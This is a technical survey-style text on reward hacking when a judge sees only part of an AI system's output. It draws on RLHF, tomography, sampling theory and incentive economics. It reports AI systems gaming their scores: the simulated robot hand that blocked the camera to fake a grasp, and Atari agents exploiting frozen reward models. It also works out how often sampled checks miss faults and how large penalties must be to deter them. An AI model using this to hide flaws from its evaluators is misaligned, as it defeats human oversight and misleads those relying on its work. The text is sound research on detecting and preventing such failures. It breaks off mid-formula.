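# Optimizing against a judge that sees only part of the output

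## The setting and three ways it fails

Many AI systems learn by producing an output, receiving a score for it, and adjusting to score higher next time. The score comes from a judge, which may be a person, another model or an automatic test. The judge often sees only part of the output, such as one picture of a solid object or the last message a software agent sends after hours of work. Training improves whatever raises the score, but not necessarily the parts the judge doesn't see. The subject here is what happens to those parts.

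The best-known case involves a robot hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method, developed with DeepMind, in which a person watches two short video clips of a system's behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. Software fits a reward function to those choices and trains the system to maximize it. One robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to place its empty hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. The animation in *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) shows that the hand was simulated. OpenAI does not report how often this happened.

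### Notation

The *full output* x is everything the system produced, whether an object, a text, a program or a sequence of actions. The *view* v(x) is what the judge receives, a function of x that discards information (in mathematics, a projection). The judge J gives the view a numerical score, J(v(x)). The *true value* V(x) is how good the full output is by the standard that the judge stands in for. In the robot's case, x is the whole movement of hand and object in space, v(x) is the clip, J is the evaluator's opinion, and V(x) depends on whether the hand is holding anything.

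If v(x) = v(x′), then J(v(x)) = J(v(x′)), so no judge, however careful, can distinguish two outputs that look the same to it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats scoring as lossy compression that gives different behaviours the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument might score equally. This compression covers the whole path from output to score. Splitting that path into v and J is useful because the judge can never recover information that v discards, but it does have access to the information that J ignores.

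There are two ways to score an output x from several views v₁, …, vₖ. *View-by-view scoring* adds or averages the separate scores J(v₁(x)), …, J(vₖ(x)). *Joint scoring* shows the judge all the views at once, J(v₁(x), …, vₖ(x)), so that contradictions between them can affect the score.

### How a system climbs toward a high score

The system being optimized is the *policy*, written π. For each situation or prompt, it assigns probabilities to possible outputs. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts the policy by trial and error so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

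In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the score comes from a *reward model*, which learns to predict human preferences and gives scores in place of people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran three processes in parallel: the policy acted and collected predicted reward, people compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and the reward model r was repeatedly fitted to the comparisons so far. The fit assumes that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)), where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of r over each clip. With language models, people compare written answers instead of clips.

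The gap between view and value came up in that work in a small way. The standard simulated robotics tasks penalize large torques, which a person watching a video cannot see, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. They changed V to fit v, which is sensible in a benchmark but doesn't help when the invisible quantity matters.

*Best-of-n selection* needs no training. The policy produces n outputs, the judge scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Researchers usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the resulting probability distribution of outputs differs from the original policy's. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

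Most RLHF training also includes a *reference penalty*, a charge for straying from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this training. The policy then maximizes

average of r(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β sets the price. The reasoning is that the reward model learned from fairly ordinary outputs, and its scores mean less the further the policy moves from them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much less. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized against the small ones. The "gold" score from the large model rose at first and later fell, while the small models' scores went on climbing. The penalty acted much like stopping early: it bought no better gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn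 that this may depend on training settings. They also point out that a tiny but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows how the useful amount of divergence depends on the number of human comparisons. With M comparisons and a permitted divergence K, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min{log M, K}. Raising K past about log M brings no further gain and risks a loss. Because of the logarithm, doubling the useful K requires squaring the number of comparisons. In both studies the reward model reads the whole answer, so they measure the harm from a faulty J when v hides nothing.

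### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking*, in ordinary use, means getting a high score in a way that does not bring the true value the score should track. In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. In the present notation, let S(π) be a policy's average score and V(π) its average true value. Score and value are *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

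S(π) < S(π′) and V(π) > V(π′).

In words, some change of policy raises the score and lowers the value. If no such pair exists, score and value are unhackable.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner cares equally about all three. If the score counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer to have those two clean. If the score counts the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen, the omission is harmless, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth strictly less to the owner.

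That safety disappears if the robot can vary its choice from day to day. Cleaning the kitchen daily and the attic on half the days averages 0.5 in score and 1.5 in value. Cleaning only the attic, on six days in ten, averages 0.6 in both, so the worse policy gets the higher score. Skalse and colleagues prove that over any set of policies with some "volume", such as all policies that may act at random, a score and a value can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them is constant. They also prove that useful unhackable scores exist over finite sets of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second theorem by adding the condition that the policies' patterns of behaviour must not all lie on one line.

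If a partial view hides a difference in true value, the score is hackable unless it is constant. Suppose x and x′ look identical to the judge but x is truly better. One policy always produces x. Another nearly always produces x′ but occasionally produces something that scores higher. The second policy has the higher average score and, if the exceptions are rare enough, the lower true value. If nothing scores higher than x, compare a policy that always produces x′ with one that nearly always produces x but occasionally produces something that scores lower. Here the first policy has the higher average score and, if the exceptions are rare enough, the lower true value.

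Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability does not guarantee hacking, since training may never come across the bad pair. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability leaves open whether the resulting policy does good or harm. In 2024, Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict test that is closer to what a developer wants to know. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out, the test considers only scores that correlate with true value under a reference policy, and it counts such a score as hackable if the policy that maximizes it has less true value than the reference policy.

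### Three failures

An *unseen part* is a part of the output that appears in no view. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and could push things under tables and into the wrong cabinets. If nobody opens the cabinets, the robot gets the same score as one that put everything away properly. The remedy is more coverage, meaning a view that includes the unseen part.

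An *unseen relation* is a fact about how parts fit together, missed because the judge never sees those parts at once. Two assistants each check half of a travel plan. Each half is in order, but the first has the traveller in Lisbon on Tuesday morning and the second has the same traveller in Oslo. Every line of the plan had a reader. More coverage would change nothing here; the remedy is joint scoring, with one reader for both halves. (Generated 3D objects with a face on every side, each face fine in its own picture, are the standard technical example.)

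In a *misread view*, the judge sees the information it needs but still gives the wrong score. For example, a cashier holds a banknote up to the light and accepts it even though the watermark is plainly missing. Seeing more of the note would not help a cashier who does not know what to look for, so the remedy is a better judge.

In practice the boundaries are less clear, because a good judge can guess at what it does not see. An experienced house buyer, for example, may suspect damp behind a freshly painted corner. Such guesses rely on seen and unseen features being correlated, as they are in ordinary houses, and optimizing the seen features for a score can break that correlation.

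The robot hand is hard to classify. Dharna and colleagues attribute the failure to the single camera position, which makes the gap between hand and object an unseen part and suggests adding a second camera. OpenAI introduces the case by saying that the method is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct, which suggests a misread view. The actual fix added depth information to the picture from the same camera. The need for this fix suggests that the original clips conveyed little about depth, so "unseen part" is probably the better label, but a more practised evaluator might have caught the trick from shadows or relative size.

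### Who chooses the view

The part of the output that the judge sees may be selected by a fixed rule or at random. A fixed rule, such as keeping the camera in one place or always showing the judge the final reply, leaves out the same part of every output, so training can consistently neglect that part. With random selection, such as a program that draws a new camera angle each time, the policy cannot prepare for one angle and has to do tolerably well from all of them. However, if the judge scores each draw alone, random selection does not help it check relations between parts that it never sees together.

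The policy itself may choose, for instance by writing the summary that the judge reads. The choice of view is then part of x, and optimization shapes it along with everything else. The robot hand comes close to this. The camera obeyed a fixed rule, but by moving, the hand decided what the camera could show. (Theorists call one form of this *deceptive inflation*, where the policy makes results look better than they are.)

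An opponent may also choose some of what the judge sees. *AI safety via debate* (2018) reports an experiment in which a fixed judge had to name a handwritten digit after seeing only six of its pixels. With pixels picked at random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, one player argued for the true digit and another for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. When the lying player had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the games. Part of that gain came from the judge having to compare only two digits instead of ten. When all ten digits stayed in play, the figure was 74.4%, still 15 points above random pixels with the same judge and the same number of pixels. The result depends on the rule that the liar could reveal only real pixels.

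### Why it matters that the judge is frozen

A *frozen judge* does not change while the system is optimized against it, so if the system learns to exploit one of the judge's mistakes, the exploit keeps earning reward. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested this on nine video games. They froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents against them from scratch. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, predicted reward rose while the real game score collapsed, and the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model had kept learning. With continued feedback, annotators could mark an exploit down as soon as it became common, and they found persistent reward hacking only with frozen feedback. Christiano and colleagues had seen a similar failure in *Pong* when they collected all comparisons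 at the start. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless volleys.

Updating the judge with new feedback can repair J, but it repairs v only if that feedback comes from someone who sees more. In most of Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, the new labels came from a program that knew the true game score, so each update brought in information from outside the agent's reach. The robot hand also trained under continuing human feedback, but its evaluators kept looking through the same camera, and the researchers had to alter the image.

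### What each kind of evidence can show

Proofs establish what can or must happen under stated assumptions, but not how often real training meets those assumptions. Mathematical models of optimization predict when the unseen part should improve or get worse, and those predictions are only as good as the models' assumptions about costs and correlations. Controlled experiments can show cause because the experimenter changes only the judge or what it sees. However, they often rely on an artificial standard of truth, such as the large reward model that stood in for people in Gao and colleagues' study. Experiments with human and model judges measure how well a given judge does on a given excerpt, usually without anyone optimizing against that judge for long. Comparisons of a partial record with a fuller one give error rates for real systems, but an error rate alone does not show whether optimization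 caused the errors. Reports from training runs show that a failure occurs outside the laboratory, but are weak evidence of how often. Dharna and colleagues, for example, present 26 anecdotes that they chose for being surprising, 16 of them newly recounted by the scientists involved.

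## What a set of views can and cannot determine

A judge cannot distinguish between outputs that share a view, so its blind spot is as large as the set of such outputs. Mathematicians have measured this set for several kinds of view, mostly X-rays and shadows. Their results don't involve an optimizer and hold for any object, regardless of how it was produced.

### Linear views and the null space

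A view is *linear* if each number in it is a weighted sum of the numbers that make up the output. If the output is a list x of n numbers, the view is Ax, where A is the matrix of weights. The *null space* of A is the set of all lists g with Ag = 0. Adding a nonzero g from the null space changes the output but not the view, since A(x + g) = Ax + Ag = Ax. Conversely, if two outputs have the same view, their difference lies in the null space. The dimension of the null space is n minus the number of linearly independent rows of A.

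Suppose the output is a 2×2 grid of numbers and the judge sees only the row sums and column sums. These four sums cannot determine the four numbers, because the row sums and the column sums add up to the same total, so only three of the sums are independent. The grid with +1, −1 in its top row and −1, +1 in its bottom row has row and column sums of zero, so adding it to any grid leaves the sums unchanged. For example, it turns (0, 1; 1, 0) into (1, 0; 0, 1).

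The rows could also stand for treated and untreated patients, the columns for recovered and still ill, and the entries for numbers of people. In the first grid, the treated patient stayed ill and the untreated one recovered, and in the second, the reverse happened. A judge who knows only that one of two patients got the drug and that one of two recovered cannot tell whether the drug helped. Every cell counts toward a row sum and a column sum, so no cell is unseen, but the sums don't show how treatment relates to recovery. Joint scoring does not supply that relation, because the judge already has both sets of sums. It helps only with relations that the combined views contain. Here the judge needs a different view, such as the sum along a diagonal.

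The null space, meaning the changes to a grid that leave every view the same, grows quickly with the size of the grid. *Bounds for discrete tomography solutions* (2011) gives a formula for its dimension, which is (m − 1)(n − 1) for row and column sums on an m×n grid. A 100×100 grid has 10,000 entries, and its 200 sums leave 9,801 dimensions undetermined.

Adding a third direction still leaves some patterns invisible if the grid is large enough. Shifting a copy of the 2×2 pattern one cell down and one cell right, then subtracting it from the original, gives a 3×3 grid with rows (+1, −1, 0), (−1, 0, +1) and (0, +1, −1). Its rows and columns still sum to zero, and so does every diagonal running down to the right, because each diagonal contains the same entries twice with opposite signs. The same step works for further directions as long as the grid has room. *Algorithms for linear time reconstruction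 by discrete tomography II* (2020) recounts that Katz found the exact condition in 1978. If each direction is a step of a cells across and b cells down, an invisible pattern, called a *ghost* or *switching function*, exists exactly when the absolute values of the a's add up to less than the grid's width and those of the b's to less than its height.

By the same rule, a single direction can be enough. If each step goes 100 cells across and one down, every line meets only one cell of the 100×100 grid, so one view determines the whole grid, but that view consists of 10,000 separate readings. In *On the Reconstruction of Static and Dynamic Discrete Structures*, Alpers and Gritzmann (2018) give a version for an unbounded grid, where one X-ray at a suitable irrational slope determines any finite set of grid points, though they doubt that it has much practical use. The number of views matters less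 than the number of independent readings in them and how precisely the judge can take those readings.

### Finitely many X-rays

An X-ray in a given direction records the total density along every line in that direction. In *Practical and mathematical aspects of the problem of reconstructing objects from radiographs* (1977), Smith, Solmon and Wagner proved that finitely many X-rays leave the inside of an object almost entirely undetermined. In Alpers and Gritzmann's statement of the result, f is an infinitely differentiable density that vanishes outside a bounded region K, and C is a closed region strictly inside K. For any finite set of directions and any smooth pattern on C, there is a smooth density g that has that pattern on C, vanishes outside K, and has the same X-rays as f in all those directions.

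In the margin between C and K, g compensates for whatever values it takes inside C. To do so it may have to go negative, which the density of real tissue cannot. If only non-negative densities are allowed, "any pattern" is too strong, but the ambiguity remains, because wherever f is positive, a small enough ghost can be added without making the density negative. The lecture notes *Analysis and X-ray tomography* (2017) also state that for any finite set of directions the invisible functions form an infinite-dimensional space.

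*Uniqueness Theorems for Tomographic Phase Retrieval with Few Diffraction Patterns* (2021) states the classical result that any infinite set of projections, or X-rays, determines a function that vanishes outside a bounded region, while for any finite set there are counterexamples. The Fourier transform, which describes a density as a mixture of waves, shows why. An X-ray fixes only the waves whose crests run parallel to the beam, since all others cancel along each line. Finitely many X-rays therefore fix the waves in finitely many directions and leave the rest undetermined. But when the density vanishes outside a bounded region, its transform is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it, and X-rays in infinitely many directions fix every coefficient of that series.

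*X-ray transforms in pseudo-Riemannian geometry* (Ilmavirta, 2016) shows that an arc of directions, however short, is enough to determine a smooth function that vanishes outside a bounded region. The requirement is much stricter for functions that fade rapidly with distance but never quite reach zero. In that case, the vectors perpendicular to the allowed directions must come arbitrarily close to every vector in space.

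Neither half of the contrast translates directly into practice. *Computerized Tomography* (Shepp and Kruskal, 1978) discusses X-rays along all lines within about 10 degrees of one axis. An exact formula recovers the density from these X-rays, but Shepp and Kruskal believe that measurement noise makes the formula useless. Hospital scanners, though, work even with finitely many views. Shepp and Kruskal explain this with a theorem of B. F. Logan, which states roughly that n views determine the waves in an object up to a frequency of about n and no further, whichever directions one picks. A density that is invisible from all n directions must therefore consist almost wholly of finer detail. So a finite set of X-rays reveals a good deal about coarse structure, and "almost entirely open" refers to objects that may contain arbitrarily fine detail.

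Prior knowledge of the object changes the number of views needed even more. The 1977 paper also proved that for almost any finite-dimensional family of objects, a single X-ray in almost any direction tells the members apart. By a theorem of Rényi, m directions determine a set of at most m − 1 points. Four suitable directions determine a convex object, meaning one with no dents or holes, as Gardner reports in *Geometric Tomography* (1995) from joint work with McMullen. In the plane, a finite set of directions fails for convex bodies only if all of them are parallel to edges of the same regular polygon, or of a stretched or slanted version of one. A judge who sees little can therefore still be right about objects, but only as long as they remain of a familiar kind.

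### Distributions seen one projection at a time

The problem with the 2×2 grid also arises, with probabilities as the entries, when the judge checks whether many outputs have the right distribution. A tester of a program that generates artificial patient records might find that ages and blood pressures are each distributed as in a real hospital. The program may still pair them wrongly, for example by giving high blood pressures to young patients.

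The *Cramér–Wold theorem* of 1936 shows that projections are enough to determine any probability distribution on ordinary d-dimensional space if they include the projection onto every line through the origin (Lyons and Zumbrun, 2016, *A Calculus Proof of the Cramér-Wold Theorem*). This includes slanted lines, so the tester would have to check every weighted sum of age and blood pressure as well as the two quantities separately.

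A finite set of projections can fail to determine a distribution, even when each projection drops only one dimension. *A Cramér–Wold theorem for elliptical distributions* (Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford, 2022) cites constructions in which a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) in d dimensions and a different distribution have identical projections onto every member of a given finite set of (d − 1)-dimensional subspaces.

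Fewer lines suffice under stronger assumptions. If both distributions have moment generating functions that are finite near the origin, which rules out heavy tails, agreement on a set of lines with positive measure is enough. *Weak convergence from projected laws on a positive-measure set of directions* (2026) extends this to sequences of distributions that approach a limit. If both distributions are *elliptical*, a family that includes the Gaussians, Fraiman and colleagues prove that (d² + d)/2 well-chosen lines suffice in d dimensions, which means three in the plane and six in space. With fewer lines, every elliptical distribution that isn't flat has the same projections onto those lines as some other elliptical distribution.

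### Silhouettes and the visual hull

Even infinitely many silhouettes can leave an object undetermined. Each silhouette confines the object to a cone that starts at the viewpoint and passes through the outline. *Visual Hull*, a project page of the Politecnico di Torino, explains that the region shared by all these cones captures all the information the silhouettes and viewpoints provide. In 1994 Aldo Laurentini defined the *visual hull* as the largest shape that has the same silhouettes as the object from every permitted viewpoint.

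If viewpoints may lie anywhere outside the object's convex hull (the shape of a tight wrapping around it), a point belongs to the visual hull exactly when every straight line through it hits the object. A hollow therefore shows up in some silhouette only where a line can pass through it and miss the object. Silhouettes can reveal the hole of a ring but not a sealed cavity. They also can't reveal the inside of a bowl, so filling the bowl to the brim with concrete would change no silhouette. Although the bowl is open at the top, a level line through any point below the rim hits the wall, and any other line hits the bowl on its way down.

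The visual hull of a convex object is the object itself. Gardner restricts the mathematics of shadows to convex bodies because holes and dents may not show. Fewer viewpoints reveal even less of the shape. If the cameras only circle a flat-lying ring at table height, its hole doesn't show in any view.

More silhouettes would not reveal the inside of the bowl, but one ordinary photograph from above would. An X-ray would reveal the sealed cavity. These hollows are unseen parts in the sense used in the previous section, and covering them requires a view that discards different information than a silhouette does.

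### Reading a random sample

So far the views were fixed in advance. Suppose instead that a report has 100 paragraphs and a judge reads 10 of them, drawn at random after the report is finished. If k paragraphs are faulty and the judge recognizes every fault in front of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − C(100 − k, 10) / C(100, 10),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For k = 10 this is about 67%. For a single faulty paragraph it is 10%. To reach 95%, the judge would have to read 25 paragraphs in the first case and 95 in the second. Random reading is thus a good way to estimate how common a fault is and a poor way to find a rare one.

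A judge that reads 10 of 100 paragraphs at random is much less likely to catch a contradiction between two paragraphs than a flaw within one. If paragraph 12 contradicts paragraph 80 and each looks fine alone, the judge must draw both. The chance of that is (10/100) × (9/99), or about 0.9%. For a 50% chance, it would have to read 71 paragraphs.

All these figures assume that the judge doesn't misread. If the judge recognizes a faulty paragraph only half the time, the 10% becomes 5%. Randomly selecting what the judge sees doesn't prevent misreading, although randomly altering the view itself, such as by cropping or rotating an image, sometimes makes a misreading harder to exploit.

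### How large a penalty must be

A low chance of detection can still deter if the penalty is high enough. Let a fault add G to the score when nobody notices it, let p be the chance of catching it, and let F be the penalty. If the policy keeps the gain either way, the fault is worth G − pF on average, so deterrence requires

F > G / p.

If the judge also cancels the gain when it catches the fault, the average is (1 − p)G − pF, and the condition becomes F > G(1 − p)/p. Under the first rule, which leaves the gain in place, the penalty must be more than 10 times the gain for a single faulty paragraph (p = 10%) and more than 110 times the gain for the contradiction between two paragraphs.

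The penalty's effect also depends on whether it applies once per report or to each fault found. Suppose the judge deducts a flat 11G from any report in which it finds at least one fault in the sample. A single fault then gains G but loses 1.1G on average, so it is unprofitable. Ten faults gain 10G but lose only about 7.4G on average, because the chance of the judge finding any of them is 67%. A flat penalty would have to exceed 100G to make every number of faults unprofitable. A penalty for each fault found needs to be only slightly above 10G, because the expected number of faults found is proportional to the number present.

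False alarms increase the penalty needed. If a faultless report is penalized with probability q, the policy's expected payoff is G − pF with the fault and −qF without it, so the condition becomes F > G/(p − q). With p = 10% and q = 5%, the penalty must be more than 20 times the gain. If q is as large as p, no penalty is large enough.

Two practical limits follow from the formula. Many scoring scales have a floor, and if the largest possible deduction is F_max, faults with p below G/F_max raise the expected score even at that deduction. Very rare penalties are also hard to learn from. At p = 1/110, there is a 63% chance that 50 faulty outputs in a row go unpunished, and during that run the policy is only rewarded for the fault.

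### Why a held-back check wears out

A *held-back check* measures the output and plays no part in optimizing it. It stops being held back once anyone acts on its results. If a developer tries many versions and keeps the ones that do well on the check, that selection is a form of optimization, even though no version trained on the check.

Repeated scoring can quickly inflate a test result even when nobody sees the answers, because each score gives a little information about all of them. Suppose someone submits 1,000 answer sheets, filled in by coin flips, for a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers. Each sheet scores close to 50%, typically within half a percentage point, and the best scores about 51.6% by luck. Using all the scores produces a larger gain. If the person reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, every sheet becomes slightly better than chance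 on this test. A majority vote of the sheets on each question then scores about 60% on the test, but still 50% on any new questions. For k submissions and n questions, with k well below n, the false gain is roughly √(k/n)/π.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack of this kind on the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. Their remedy is a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it beats the same competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that previous best. Most coin-flip submissions then reveal nothing, and Blum and Hardt prove that the best displayed score stays close to the truth even after a very large number of submissions.

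Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, protect a wider range of questions. Their algorithm compares each statistic on the training data with its value on the held-back data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the held-back set. If they disagree, it returns the held-back figure with random noise added and counts that answer toward a limit. In one of their experiments the labels were random, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. An analyst who reused an ordinary held-back set to pick variables got an apparent accuracy above 60%, whereas the new algorithm correctly reported about 50%.

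Both methods protect against fitting the accidents of a particular sample, but neither covers any more of the output. If the held-back check consists of fresh row and column sums, it cannot detect the 2×2 ghost, whether on the first use or any later one. Held-back software tests have both weaknesses, because reusing them leaks information about them and they miss any behaviour that no test exercises, however carefully the developer guards the results.

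### Proofs that a few random reads can check

Random reading reliably catches a single error in one class of outputs. The *PCP theorem* (for probabilistically checkable proofs), which Arora, Lund and colleagues completed in 1992, covers any statement whose ordinary proof a computer can check in polynomial time. Such a proof can be rewritten in a special format, at most polynomially longer, so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. A correctly written proof of a true statement always passes, while anything offered as a proof of a false statement fails with probability at least one half. Twenty independent rounds reduce the chance of accepting a false statement to below one in a million.

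A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose a solution is a string of bits that must satisfy 100 equations, each of which requires a certain group of bits to contain an odd or an even number of ones. If only one equation fails, checking one at random finds it 1% of the time. Now suppose the author also supplies a table that lists, for every possible group of bits, whether the number of ones is odd or even. The checker flips a coin for each equation to decide whether to include it, adds the included equations together into a single equation about one group, and looks that group up in the table. The combined equation fails exactly when it includes an odd number of failed equations. If any equations fail, this happens half the time, so a single lookup now detects the failure with 50% probability.

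The author might fill in the table dishonestly. To test this, the checker picks two random groups of bits and looks up their entries, along with the entry for the group of bits that belong to exactly one of the two. In an honest table, the first two entries determine the third. A table that nearly always passes must agree with some honest table in nearly all its entries, and the checker can avoid the few doctored ones by working out any entry it needs from two random ones. Equations of this simple kind are easy to solve anyway, so for hard problems the author adds a second table covering products of bits, and the checker tests the two tables against each other. For a 100-bit solution the first table has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, about 10³⁰, and much of the work behind the full theorem went into finding codes that allow the same checks at a manageable length.

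The method works because the encoding spreads every bit of the solution over half the table, so any error affects a large part of it. An ordinary report has no such redundancy. A false figure in paragraph 12 leaves the other 99 paragraphs unchanged, which is why the chance of finding it was 10%. Re-encoding the report afterwards would not help, because the table could only be used to check that the text satisfies a list of equations, and nobody has equations for whether a summary is fair or a source reliable. A computation can be written as equations because each step follows from the one before by a fixed rule. Cryptographers use descendants of these proofs to check computations run on machines they don't trust.

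## Models of what an optimizer does with the unseen part

A judge's null space contains every change that the judge cannot detect. Which of these changes occur in training depends on how much effort it takes to get the unseen part right and on how the policy behaved before training. Models based on effort predict that the unseen part gets worse, while models based on the policy's earlier behaviour predict that, for any given seen part, the unseen part stays roughly as it was before training.

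### Effort moves to the measured task

Economists studied the cost side first. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The worker chooses efforts t = (t₁, …, tₙ) at a personal cost C(t). The employer sees only signals x = μ(t) + noise, and pays a fixed sum plus α·x, where α sets the pay for each signal. The worker therefore chooses the efforts that maximize

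α·μ(t) − C(t).

A task that affects no signal adds nothing to the first term, whatever it is worth to the employer.

If how tired people get depends only on their total hours of work, higher pay for one task draws hours away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is a plan to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to give up on curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills that the tests cover. The model partly supports the critics, because it shows that a fixed wage can be better than any bonus. A fixed wage gives teachers no reason to favour the tested material, though it only works if they do some teaching without a bonus. More generally, the harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the incentive for the measured task should be.

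In machine learning, a constant score is the counterpart of a fixed wage, and the policy learns nothing from it. A weaker incentive corresponds to less optimization, such as a higher β in the reference penalty or a smaller n in best-of-n selection. A model doesn't get tired, but limits on output length and computing time can constrain it as the length of the working day constrains a worker.

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) concluded that firms should usually avoid strong financial incentives. He mentions the bank Wells Fargo, where such incentives led some managers to sell phony accounts. Faking accounts goes further than neglecting an unmeasured task, because it raised the measured number.

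The lecture also covers the *informativeness principle* of 1979, which states that an extra signal is worth using only if it carries information about what the agent did that the existing signals don't. For example, suppose an insurer wants customers to lock their doors, and the size of a burglary loss doesn't depend on the lock. The insurer should charge customers a fixed amount for any burglary, because charging more for a bigger loss adds nothing. A second camera right beside the first is of little use for the same reason.

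### When omitted attributes fall to their minimum

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask how far a powerful optimizer will neglect what its objective omits. They describe the world by L attributes s₁, …, s_L, and human utility U increases with each of them. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function, and each attribute sᵢ has a lower bound bᵢ. A robot maximizes a proxy that increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.

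Their Theorem 1 states that if the process settles at some state, every ignored attribute is at its floor there. To prove this, suppose an ignored attribute ended above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly and use the room this frees under the constraint to raise an attribute the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the process had not reached its maximum.

The argument requires the resource constraint C to rise strictly with every attribute, so that everything people value draws on one shared budget. If lowering the unseen part frees nothing that the seen part can use, the theorem doesn't apply. A cupboard maker may leave the back unpainted to save money, but has no such reason to paint it an ugly colour. Some qualities also improve together. For example, clear structure can help a program pass the judge's tests and make it easier to maintain, which nobody scores.

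Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a utility of 16. As the robot shifts resources evenly toward revenue and engagement, utility first rises to its maximum of 20, when every attribute is at 5. It then falls to 14.1, lower than at the start, when revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the other two reach zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

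Gao and colleagues' gold score rose and fell in a similar way even though nothing was hidden from the judge, so the curve alone isn't enough to tell whether an omitted attribute or a faulty judge produced it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call Theorem 1 unsurprising and note that the result may not be bad, since a floor can be tolerable. Their Theorem 2 gives a condition under which it is bad, roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. Then for any level of utility, however low, optimization eventually brings utility down to that level or below, provided that the floor of an ignored attribute is low enough. The condition is also necessary for this to hold for every proxy that ignores an attribute. The condition is plausible where each further gain in an attribute matters less and takes more to achieve.

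The paper also examines two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every ignored attribute exactly as it found it, in which case a suitable proxy rises only when utility does. However, somebody has to tell the robot what to leave alone, which is difficult when the list of ignored attributes is long or unknown. The second is to update the proxy frequently, so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most relative to their cost. This guarantees improvement for a while if the robot doesn't waste resources or move too fast. With some further assumptions about the shapes of U and C, combining both remedies leads to the best feasible state. But the person updating the proxy must see the whole state, including the attributes the proxy ignores, so frequent updates don't help a judge who sees only what the proxy covers.

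### Counting everything at the wrong rate

Even a proxy that counts every attribute can still lead to low utility. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to proxies that rise with every attribute but whose trade-offs between attributes differ from people's. Optimizing such a proxy leads to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. The paper proves that when the feasible region is bounded, optimizing some proxy of this kind lowers utility to a level η or below if and only if some point on the frontier has utility of at most η.

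Their example is an automated restaurant where both the number of meals and customer satisfaction matter. A proxy that rises with both can still be highest where the restaurant serves the most meals and satisfies nobody. In the recommender example with floors at zero, the worst frontier points put everything into one attribute, for a utility of 10. A proxy that counts all four attributes can therefore end with lower utility than the proxy that ignored two, which ended at 14.1. This is a misread view, since the proxy leaves nothing out.

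Cross and colleagues prove an even more pessimistic result for value functions that vary continuously over a bounded world. Suppose developers can check that a proxy is within some tolerance of human value on all but a tiny fraction of states. However strict the check, some proxy passes it and still leads to the worst possible state. They construct such a proxy by adding a thin spike at the state that people like least. Like the frontier theorem, this proves that bad proxies exist but doesn't show that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their spike as unnatural.

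### More tools, more relations to check

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's idea to AI agents and allow for a policy that partly cares about the right things. Quality has N dimensions, of which the evaluation covers K. A dimension has true weight wᵢ and, if the evaluation covers it, reward weight rᵢ. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort as if its weights were

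λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for covered dimensions and (1 − λ)wᵢ for the others.

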